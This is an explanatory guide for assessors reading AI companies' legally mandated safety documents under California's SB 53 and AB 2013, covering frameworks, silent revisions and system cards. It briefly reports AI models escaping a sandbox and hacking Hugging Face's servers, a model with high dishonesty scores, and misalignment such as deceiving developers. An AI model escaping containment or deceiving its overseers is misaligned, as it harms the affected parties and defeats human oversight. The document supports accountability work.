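California also requires developers to document their training data publicly, under a law separate from SB 53. The Generative Artificial Intelligence: Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released to Californians since January 2022 (Goodwin, 2026). It applies to companies of any size and has no general exemption for models whose weights anyone can download. The law is useful for older models because it already requires documentation for a model from 2023 if Californians could use it, whereas the EU doesn't require a summary for such a model until August 2027.

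Developers must cover 12 topics. Some go beyond the EU's questions, including how many data points the datasets contain, whether they include personal information, and when the developer first used them. On other points the law requires less. Developers have to state whether they used synthetic data but not which models generated it, and they don't have to list domains or crawlers. The law also provides no standard form with fixed ranges for size, so two developers' answers are harder to compare.

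The published documents describe training data in general terms. OpenAI describes its systems together and groups their data into broad sources, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It says it began collecting data around 2018. xAI also names broad groups, and Anthropic has published a disclosure too. An assessor can use these documents to confirm that a company uses a type of source, but a description that covers many systems gives little evidence about any one model.

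Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* criticises both Anthropic's disclosure and the law. It objects that the law requires developers to report minor details, such as when they began using a dataset, but not whether the training data contains biological weapons information or test questions, or what specific steps they took to filter such material out. These omissions are serious for a risk assessor, and the EU template has much the same ones.

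xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argues that California is forcing it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, taking its trade secrets without compensation, and enforcing a law too vague to follow. California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product, that the law asks only for high-level descriptions, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

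On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement of California's AI data disclosure law while xAI's case against it continued. He found that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). He treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech, which the government can regulate more easily than other speech. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in which the institute asked the appeals court to use a similarly relaxed standard.

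The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI found no published decision as of 28 November, and the duty to publish remained in force.

The appeal concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief, so a ruling in its favour would not strike down the law for every developer. It could still lead xAI to withdraw its disclosure and encourage other companies to challenge the law too. An assessor who plans to cite the California documents should save copies before the court rules.

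## Reading the frontier AI frameworks

A frontier AI framework describes what a company plans to do about the dangers of its models, including models it hasn't built yet. An assessor can use it to learn which dangers the company looks for, what level of model ability would worry it, and what it has promised to do if a model reaches that level. Many of these promises are too vague for an outsider to check.

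### The ten required topics

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a framework to cover ten topics, all concerned with catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

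The table lists the ten topics with OpenAI's answers from its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 as its framework under SB 53.

| Required topic | What OpenAI wrote |
|---|---|
| Use of national, international and industry standards | Its approach draws on ISO 42001 and the US NIST risk framework, among others |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control |
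| Safeguards based on the assessments | OpenAI tailors them "as appropriate", with no list for each tier |
| Review before release or extensive internal use | OpenAI checks that the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels" |
| Outside evaluators | OpenAI "may solicit" their input |
| Updates to the framework | A yearly review; reasons published within 30 days of a material change |
| Security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Encryption, access controls, monitoring and outside testing |
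| Critical safety incidents | Response teams and an incident plan, which the framework only outlines |
| Internal governance | A Safety Advisory Group; material changes go to a board committee |
| Risk from internal use | The framework applies to internal models "in some cases" |

The law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each of ten topics but sets no standard for the approach. A company can meet the requirement on outside evaluation by writing that it may consult outsiders, even if it never does. An assessor who finds all ten topics covered can therefore call the framework complete, but can't conclude from this that the company's precautions are adequate.

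OpenAI's answer on internal use is the least detailed of the ten. It is also the hardest for outsiders to supplement, because the law keeps the regular summaries of internal-use risk confidential.

The terms can also be narrower than they sound. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the hack. Most of the act's definition of a critical safety incident covers only events that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. A company can therefore keep a promise to report "critical safety incidents" without reporting every serious failure.

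One argument for leaving the standards open comes from the policy analyst Dean Ball, who says AI changes too fast for policymakers to define the best ones. Gallagher, who writes about the work of the watchdog group the Midas Project, recounts this argument in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher accepts that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical standards but objects to letting the companies write their own.

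### Turning a framework into a list of commitments

A framework sets out a company's intentions and decision rules but doesn't measure any model. For example, OpenAI's second tier for CBRN risk begins where a model meaningfully helps a person with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. That definition doesn't show whether OpenAI's tests would detect a model at that level.

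An assessor using a framework should copy out each sentence that commits the company to do something and note four things about it: the threshold (the level of ability or risk that matters), the trigger (the event that obliges the company to check, such as a release), the actor (whoever decides), and the consequence (what the company must then do). The assessor should then ask what an outsider would see if the company broke the commitment.

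| Commitment in OpenAI's framework | Threshold | Trigger | Actor | Consequence | Could an outsider tell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back a model that is too risky | "Acceptable" risk, with no figure | Planned deployment | Not named; the Safety Advisory Group advises | No deployment until new safeguards reduce the risk | No |
| Explain changes to the framework | A "material" update | The update | Legal team oversees the process | Published reasons within 30 days | Usually, by comparing saved copies |
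| Assess the framework | None | Every 12 months | Not named | An internal assessment | Only if OpenAI publishes it |
| Consult outside experts | None | None | OpenAI | None, since it only "may" do so | There is nothing to break |

The first commitment matters most for safety, but outsiders cannot check it. They can easily check the second, which concerns paperwork. An assessor can quote the first as a stated intention, but should not cite it as evidence that OpenAI's released models pose an acceptable risk.

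A numerical threshold helps because anyone can compare it with a model's score, but a company can still dispute which models it covers. According to Gallagher, xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 didn't apply because it was not yet in force, but the episode is a good reason to note the scope of each commitment.

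The conditions that trigger a new evaluation can be just as vague. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after a "material increase in performance", but it gives no figure for "material" and makes the judgement itself. In February 2026 it updated its Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Most readers would call that increase material. Google at first told the Midas Project that its existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, then added that it had run further safety evaluations.

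Firm thresholds also put pressure on the people who apply them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety policy, said its original commitments created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. Even so, when a company reports that a model falls just below a threshold that would trigger burdensome requirements, an assessor should look especially hard for independent evidence.

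### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent dispute about a framework under SB 53 arose within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first that the company treated as having High capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, a policy that predates the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explained that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but could not rule it out.

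The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore the law, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misalignment. These safeguards are for cases where a model deceives its developers, sabotages their research or otherwise acts against their intentions. GPT-5.3-Codex had a High rating in cybersecurity, and the group read the framework as requiring the safeguards for any model with that rating.

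OpenAI rejected this, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It said the extra safeguards applied only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI said it had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, so the safeguards were not required. In the system card, it called the framework's existing wording ambiguous and acknowledged that it could be read as requiring safeguards regardless of the model's autonomy.

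The two readings raise different factual questions. If the Midas Project was right about the wording, an outsider could largely settle the matter from the system card. OpenAI had published the High rating and written that its monitoring of internal use, which did not work in real time, would not have been "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". OpenAI did have other safeguards against users misusing the model for hacking, but the dispute was not about those.

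If OpenAI was right, the remaining question is whether the model had long-range autonomy, which an outsider can't settle. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this ability and relied on substitutes. It told Nolan that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. The system card contains evidence on both sides. OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in hacking exercises, and US government testers watched the model make progress on difficult tasks for tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in security company Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks.

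OpenAI's reading has a sensible rationale, since a model that could hack well but not work independently for long would have trouble stealing its own weights or sabotaging a research programme. But the objections are stronger. OpenAI explained what it meant in the document that accompanied the release, when it could have clarified the framework beforehand. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had read the relevant documents, did not find the wording ambiguous, and Gallagher names two other outside analysts who agreed.

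OpenAI also handled uncertainty in opposite ways for cybersecurity and autonomy. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of ability. On autonomy, it treated a lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards, even though its tests were weak.

An assessor doesn't have to decide who was right in law. They can accurately write that OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity and released it without safeguards that critics say its framework required, and that OpenAI disputes the critics' reading. The case also shows that a framework may be a poor guide to how a company will behave. Someone who had read the framework as the critics did would have expected the safeguards, and OpenAI gave its explanation only when it released the model.

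Only California's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53. The act excuses misleading statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. When Nolan asked, the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The office's later public action concerned a different event, the Hugging Face hack. It served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026 as part of its investigation of the hack, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company on 16 November, claiming that it created a public nuisance and made deceptive promises about safety, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*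 (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

The official summary of the suit, in the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), mentions neither SB 53 nor GPT-5.3-Codex. An assessor should check the complaint before citing the case as enforcement of a framework.

### When a company has two frameworks

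Before reading a framework closely, an assessor needs to know whether it is the one that binds the company. Anthropic, for example, has had a Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023 and published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) names the new document as the company's framework for SB 53 and describes the older one as a voluntary policy.

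Anthropic said the voluntary policy would reflect its view of best practice, even where that went further than the law or differed from it. This arrangement could encourage ambition, since a company may promise more when failing to keep a promise does not expose it to a fine. Gallagher is more critical. She calls the compliance framework much thinner than the policy and objects that it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because the company designed it to be easy to satisfy.

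In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its voluntary policy the commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. An assessor would have been wrong to treat that commitment as a legal duty even before Anthropic removed it. The law still applies to what the voluntary policy says, though, because SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in.

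OpenAI now has two documents as well. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its duties in California and also serves as the public summary of its safety framework under the European code of practice. OpenAI has kept the Preparedness Framework alongside it. This led the Midas Project to make a second accusation, reported in September in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had not published risk tiers from the new framework for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. It had assessed both under the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53.

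The text supports part of the accusation. OpenAI promises to use the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and it has no tiers for harmful manipulation, the framework's fourth category of risk. For cyberattacks, an assessor can translate between the documents, because the description of Tier 2 is almost the same as the Preparedness Framework's definition of High. The missing assessment of loss of control is harder to excuse, because the new framework has tiers for it and SB 53 requires a release report to summarise the assessments a company made under its framework.

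An assessor should therefore read both documents and record which one each commitment comes from, with the version and date. The assessor should use the compliance framework to determine what a company must do under SB 53. The voluntary framework is often more informative about what the company intends, and may be needed to understand its test results, as it is for OpenAI's.

### How twelve frameworks scored on 65 criteria

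*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) systematically compares the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish them. It scores each framework on 65 criteria, which come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and fall into four equally weighted areas.

Each criterion has a score from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for the highest possible standard. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored three of the areas and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores. The team published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a reader can check any of them.

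Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. The last column of the table shows what a company would score if it copied the best answer to each criterion from any of the twelve.

| Area | Median | Highest company | Best answers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
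| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |

The companies scored lowest on the information a reader would need to judge their decisions. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. None scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, and nine companies scored zero for looking for kinds of risk not yet identified. The companies did better on procedure, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model.

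Stelling and colleagues measured the frameworks against an ideal that they call aspirational. SB 53 requires far less, so a score as low as 18% is not evidence that a company broke the law. The researchers scored what companies had written and could not see what the companies did, so vague wording would lower a careful company's score, and detailed promises would raise a company's score even if it ignored them. They disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%.

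The scores are also out of date for the two leaders. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which version 3 replaced in February 2026. The researchers scored that policy instead of Anthropic's new compliance framework because it was more comprehensive, so the score never applied to the framework. OpenAI's 33% is for its Preparedness Framework and does not cover the document it published in May 2026. The scores for Google DeepMind and xAI do reflect updates those companies made in 2025, during the study.

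The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is more recent and covers companies' safety practices more broadly. KQED reported in July 2026 that, according to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development. That finding is a reason not to rely on the older scores, but it doesn't provide new scores for the frameworks. An assessor who needs a new score could apply the 65 published criteria to the current texts, starting with the few relevant to their question.

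## Finding what changed between versions of a framework

Companies keep rewriting their frameworks, so an assessor who works from an old version may credit a company with a promise it has withdrawn. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained a commitment to pause on its own, which the company dropped in February 2026, so an assessment that correctly reported the commitment in January was out of date by March. Version 3.0 instead makes Anthropic's promises to delay development depend on what its competitors are doing. For example, Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

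Secondary sources can pass on the same mistake. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' frameworks by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists version 2.2 as Anthropic's policy. A careful reader can see that this is out of date because METR names the version, but not if someone repeats the finding without the version number.

### What the rules require after a revision

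*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the part of SB 53 on frameworks, requires a large frontier developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

The European code asks companies for more detail about changes but has them publish less. Under Measure 1.3 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signatories include with each update a version number, a date and a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. They must give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming it. The public may get only a summary of the framework, or nothing, and may never see the changelog.

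Neither set of rules requires a list of every change. A company could satisfy California's rules by publishing its new framework with a paragraph saying that it updated its thresholds to reflect recent research. Readers would still have to work out which thresholds changed and whether they became stricter.

### How Zhu traced 710 commitments

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how much readers can learn about such changes from the developers' own accounts. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks. The archive has 43 framework files, nine related documents and whatever each developer published about its revisions. Seven of the developers had issued at least two versions, and Zhu traced twelve of their revisions in full.

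For each revision, Zhu listed the commitments in the old version, looked for the matching passages in the new one, and searched the new one for additions. This produced 710 commitments. A commitment is any statement that the company will follow a practice, whether the wording is "must" or only "may".

SB 53 doesn't define "material", so Zhu wrote a definition for individual commitments. A change is material if it alters at least one of six things:

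- what the commitment covers
- the threshold or event that triggers it
- who has to act
- how strongly it binds the company
- what the company will disclose
- what happens as a result

Replacing "will" with "may" is a material change, and so is dropping an item from a list that begins with "including". Moving a sentence to another section or dropping an item from a list of examples is not material.

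Zhu then asked what someone would learn about each material change from the company's account alone.

| Code | What the reader would learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | That the commitment changed, and in which direction | Meta wrote that its measure for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Partly announced | That something in this area changed, but not how | Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting" how often it reviews its framework, which had gone from every six months to at least every twelve |
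| Silent | Nothing about this commitment | OpenAI listed twelve changes but left out that outside research and government access had become optional |

Two rates follow from the codes:

- Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / material changes
- Lenient rate = silent / material changes

The difference between them is the share of changes that a company announced only in part. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so it has no rate.

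### Anthropic's revision from 2.2 to 3.0

This revision had 86 material changes, the most in the study. Zhu coded 28 as announced, 31 as partly announced and 27 as silent. The strict rate is (27 + 31) / 86, or 0.67, and the lenient rate is 27 / 86, or 0.31. Someone who read only Anthropic's account would have learned the direction of about a third of the changes and nothing about nearly another third.

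Anthropic (2026) explained its reasons at length in its announcement. It wrote that tests often could not settle whether a model had passed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company might be unable to implement some of the stricter safeguards. These reasons are useful to an assessor, but they don't identify the commitments that changed. For example, version 2.2 called for a comprehensive assessment when a model improved by the equivalent of four times the effective computing power. Anthropic announced that it would now publish risk reports every three to six months, but didn't mention that it had dropped the fourfold trigger. Zhu coded this change as partly announced. Anthropic also silently removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

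Even the strict rate counts as announced one change that Anthropic did not specifically mention, which was the removal of version 2.2's commitment to delete model weights in some circumstances. Zhu counted it because Anthropic had said it was loosening its unilateral commitments in general. An assessor interested in model weights would still have had to compare the texts to find the removal.

### Results for six companies

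| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or moved them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
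| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

Across these eight revisions, 252 of 392 material changes (64%, the strict rate) were silent or only partly announced. The lenient rate is 30%. If an assessor counts changed sections instead of individual commitments, the rates fall to 49% and 20%, because one announced change makes the whole section count as announced.

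Long accounts were not much better than short ones. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long. The strict rate tended to be lower when a company listed more separate changes, but eight revisions are too few to establish this.

Including xAI's revisions, Zhu found that 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. If the 173 commitments that companies added are also counted, these changes make up about 48% of all material changes. An assessor who quotes the 75% should say that it covers only existing commitments, or readers may think that the frameworks were shrinking.

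Companies also announced weakenings less clearly than strengthenings. By the strict measure, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent. By the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. So companies left out weakenings altogether about as often as strengthenings, but they more often described weakenings too vaguely for a reader to tell what had changed.

An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged that version 3.1 strengthened the framework overall. Zhu counted ten changes that strengthened it and six that weakened it. DeepMind clearly announced eight of the ten that strengthened it, but none of the six that weakened it.

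Zhu found no fall in silence after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before that date and 67% for the five after it. This is a weak test of the law. One of the later revisions, Anthropic's version 3.0, belongs to its voluntary policy rather than the compliance framework it publishes under SB 53. Without it, the rate is still 67% (102 of 153), but four revisions are too few to rule out an effect of the law.

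### The "2x" that DeepMind dropped

In version 2.0 of DeepMind's framework, a model reached the threshold for speeding up AI research if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, progress had to be "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and only a model that had already been used this way could reach the threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions of critical capability levels. Zhu coded the change as partly announced because DeepMind said it had revised the definitions but didn't say in which direction this one had moved.

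The "2x" was only an example, so DeepMind never promised to act at exactly that rate. But it gave outsiders a rough idea of what "substantially" meant, and the dates gave them a baseline, so an assessor could have asked whether progress was now about twice as fast as in 2020–2024. Under the new wording, DeepMind can choose the historical period and decide how much faster is substantial.

Removing "can" may matter more, because the new threshold is met only once a model has actually accelerated research. The old one also covered a model that was able to do so but hadn't been used that way.

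Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, keeps the new wording. Its changelog lists the changes in 3.1 but gives only dates and links for earlier versions, so a reader who starts with version 3.1 would have to open version 2.0 to learn that the earlier wording included a number.

### How reliable the study is

Zhu designed the codebook, made the final decisions on disputed cases and believed the hypothesis being tested. No other person coded the changes independently. Language models assisted with the first round of coding, repeated it three times, and later recoded the disputed cases and a sample of 50. All were Claude models, made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. There is no sign that their coding favoured Anthropic, but human coders would be a better check.

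The second coders agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material, but much less on how well a company had announced them. Agreement on the announcements was 0.59 and 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partly announced.

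Zhu re-examined the disputed cases and moved many from silent to partly announced, which lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%. The strict rate counts both codes, so it fell only from 67% to 64%. On the sample of 50, the second coders' strict rates were 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under Zhu's codes. The finding that companies leave a large share of changes unclear therefore seems fairly reliable, but the exact percentages do not. The difference between weakenings and strengthenings is less reliable because it depends on the line between announced and partly announced.

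The sample is also small, at eight revisions by six companies. Anthropic and Meta account for 246 of the 392 changes, or 63%, so the pooled rates mostly describe those two. Zhu did not measure revisions of comparable documents in other industries, so a strict rate of 64% might be unusually high or might be normal for company policies in general.

Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. Changelog writers may describe their aims and overlook the effects on individual commitments, or they may simply be enthusiastic about the new measures. A change missing from the changelog isn't evidence of a breach either, because SB 53 requires developers to justify changes but not to list them all. Zhu argues that the law should also require a complete list, with the direction of each change.

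### Citing, comparing and rescoring

An assessor should cite a framework by its title, version number and effective date, and add the date they saved their copy to show which text they used. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced without a new version label. Most of the differences were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta changed the scope of its version 1.1 so that it no longer covered models that only matched the frontier. Two people could therefore have cited "version 1.1" correctly and disagreed about which models it covered.

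The next step is to compare the full texts of the old and new versions. Some companies make this easier by publishing a redline, a copy with every edit marked. Anthropic has published one for five of its eight revisions, although not for version 3.0. Anthropic described the changes in version 3.1 as two minor updates that did not significantly change the policy's substance, along with some smaller edits. Zhu found five material changes, four of which weakened a commitment. All five were marked in the redline, but Anthropic clearly announced only three in its prose descriptions.

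A redline gives a spelling correction the same prominence as a deleted safeguard, so the assessor still has to read each marked passage and ask whether it changes any of Zhu's six features. If a commitment has disappeared, they should check the company's other documents before recording it as withdrawn. Anthropic, for example, moved its commitments on security audits into its compliance framework without saying so in its account of version 3.0.

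Changes to that compliance framework are hard to trace. Its changelog covers four versions, but Zhu could not find the first three on the portal that hosts the document. According to the changelog, Anthropic revised its risk tiers in all four categories in version 1.1 "to better align with our evolving threat models". Only someone who saved the earlier text can tell whether the tiers became stricter. Anthropic keeps a better record of its safety roadmap, a set of public goals that it does not treat as binding. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of each old goal, with the date Anthropic set it and what became of it.

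An assessor should rescore a framework after each revision, or at least rescore the criteria that the changes affect. Until then, the old score should be labeled with the version it was based on. Anthropic went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in less than five months, so it is worth checking for a new version just before publishing.

An assessor who doesn't check whether a threshold changed between versions can misread a company's statements about meeting it. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then called AI R&D-4. This was the lower threshold for AI research in version 2.2 of its framework, and it concerned fully automating entry-level research work. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic announced in a filing to investors that it had "met this threshold" for AI research. The November threshold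 concerned AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve, and Anthropic based its decision on the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in current ones. The two statements therefore don't show that Anthropic's models crossed a threshold between February and November.

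## Reading the transparency reports published at release

Release reports are the most useful of the mandated documents for judging what a model can do, because they have to give results for a particular model, while frameworks contain a company's plans. Most of the results are self-reported, though, and companies leave out different details of how they got them. Similar scores may come from tests run in very different ways.

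### The two tiers of SB 53

Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law firm ZwillGen lists seven basic items for this report: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses, and any general restrictions or conditions on use.

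A large frontier developer must add four more:

- a summary of the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its framework
- the results of those assessments
- how far third-party evaluators took part
- any other steps it took to follow the framework

Basic items, such as supported languages, rarely change what an assessor believes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that Claude is multilingual and that quality varies by language. The information about restrictions is more useful. Fable and Mythos have identical weights, but Fable blocks high-risk requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for vetted users. An assessor can conclude that the two have the same underlying abilities and that safeguards and vetting limit who can use the dangerous ones.

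The additional items can be much more informative. Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates that model as the company's first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

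### System cards as release reports

SB 53 lets a developer meet these requirements by publishing a system card or model card. OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards before the law took effect, so the law mostly made their existing practice compulsory. It does not prescribe a common format, a minimum length or a set of tests.

OpenAI published a full card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covered GPT-6.1 Terra in October, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covered two models in November. An assessor who searched only for documents with "Sol" or "Luna" in the title could miss the September appendix and wrongly record the reports for both models as missing. The Astra card still has its original date at the top, so only the change log shows when the appendix was added.

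Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is a PDF of more than 200 pages, but it doesn't contain the whole safety argument. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports on all its models, and it uses each card to explain how the new model changes the conclusions of the latest report. An assessor who reads only the card may miss the reasoning behind those conclusions.

Companies also correct cards after release. Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after publishing it. Anyone who had copied those figures on the first day would have attributed them to the wrong configuration. Nearly three weeks after release, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test that it had set up incorrectly. A citation to a card therefore needs the version's date as well as the title.

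### Seven questions to ask about a result

| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| Which version of the model did the testers use? | An earlier version may be weaker or stronger than the released one |
| Were the safeguards on or off? | Safeguards can hide an ability that the model has |
| How hard did the testers try to draw out the ability? | A low score may reflect a weak attempt |
| How many attempts did the model get? | More attempts give it more chances to succeed |
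| Who or what is the comparison group? | A score means little without one |
| What threshold did the company set? | The threshold may be for one test, not for the risk itself |
| Who ran the test? | The developer may have controlled the method and the summary |

"Safeguards off" can mean at least two things. Developers often test a helpful-only version of the model, which they have not trained to refuse harmful requests. They may also turn off the classifiers (separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers) and test the ordinary model, which still refuses some requests. A helpful-only version usually gives better evidence of what someone could do with stolen weights, while a test with every safeguard on is better evidence of what a member of the public could get from the product.

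A company may publish scores for the same family of models from tests with different levels of safeguards. Most benchmark scores on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, come from tests with safeguards on. Anthropic used versions with fewer safeguards for the biological tests in its September card. An assessor should not use a product-page score to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because the safeguards may have lowered the score.

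How hard testers try can also affect what a result means. In one cybersecurity test, OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used browser without expert guidance. OpenAI used the highest reasoning setting it names and let the model run up to 64 subagents (copies that work on parts of a task). Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public version. A low score from a single agent given an hour would be much weaker evidence of safety than a failure under these conditions.

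The same model can look reliable or unreliable depending on how many attempts it gets. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in four attempts is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. In the security company Irregular's test of long attacks, Astra solved nine of ten challenges at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. The first figure matters more when an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and the second when the attacker has only one chance.

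### Two nearly identical virology scores

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI published its Astra card two days later. Both reported a score on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), whose questions on laboratory virology include images. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 and Astra scored 57.8%. The table shows what each company published about its result.

| Question | Claude Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Comparable? |
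|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Partly clear: the final version or an earlier helpful-only one | A pre-release version, not the helpful-only one | No |
| Safeguards | Partly clear: refusals removed for several tests of this kind | Classifiers off; refused questions excluded from the score | No |
| Effort | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| Attempts | Partly clear: an average over all trials, with no number | Not stated | No |
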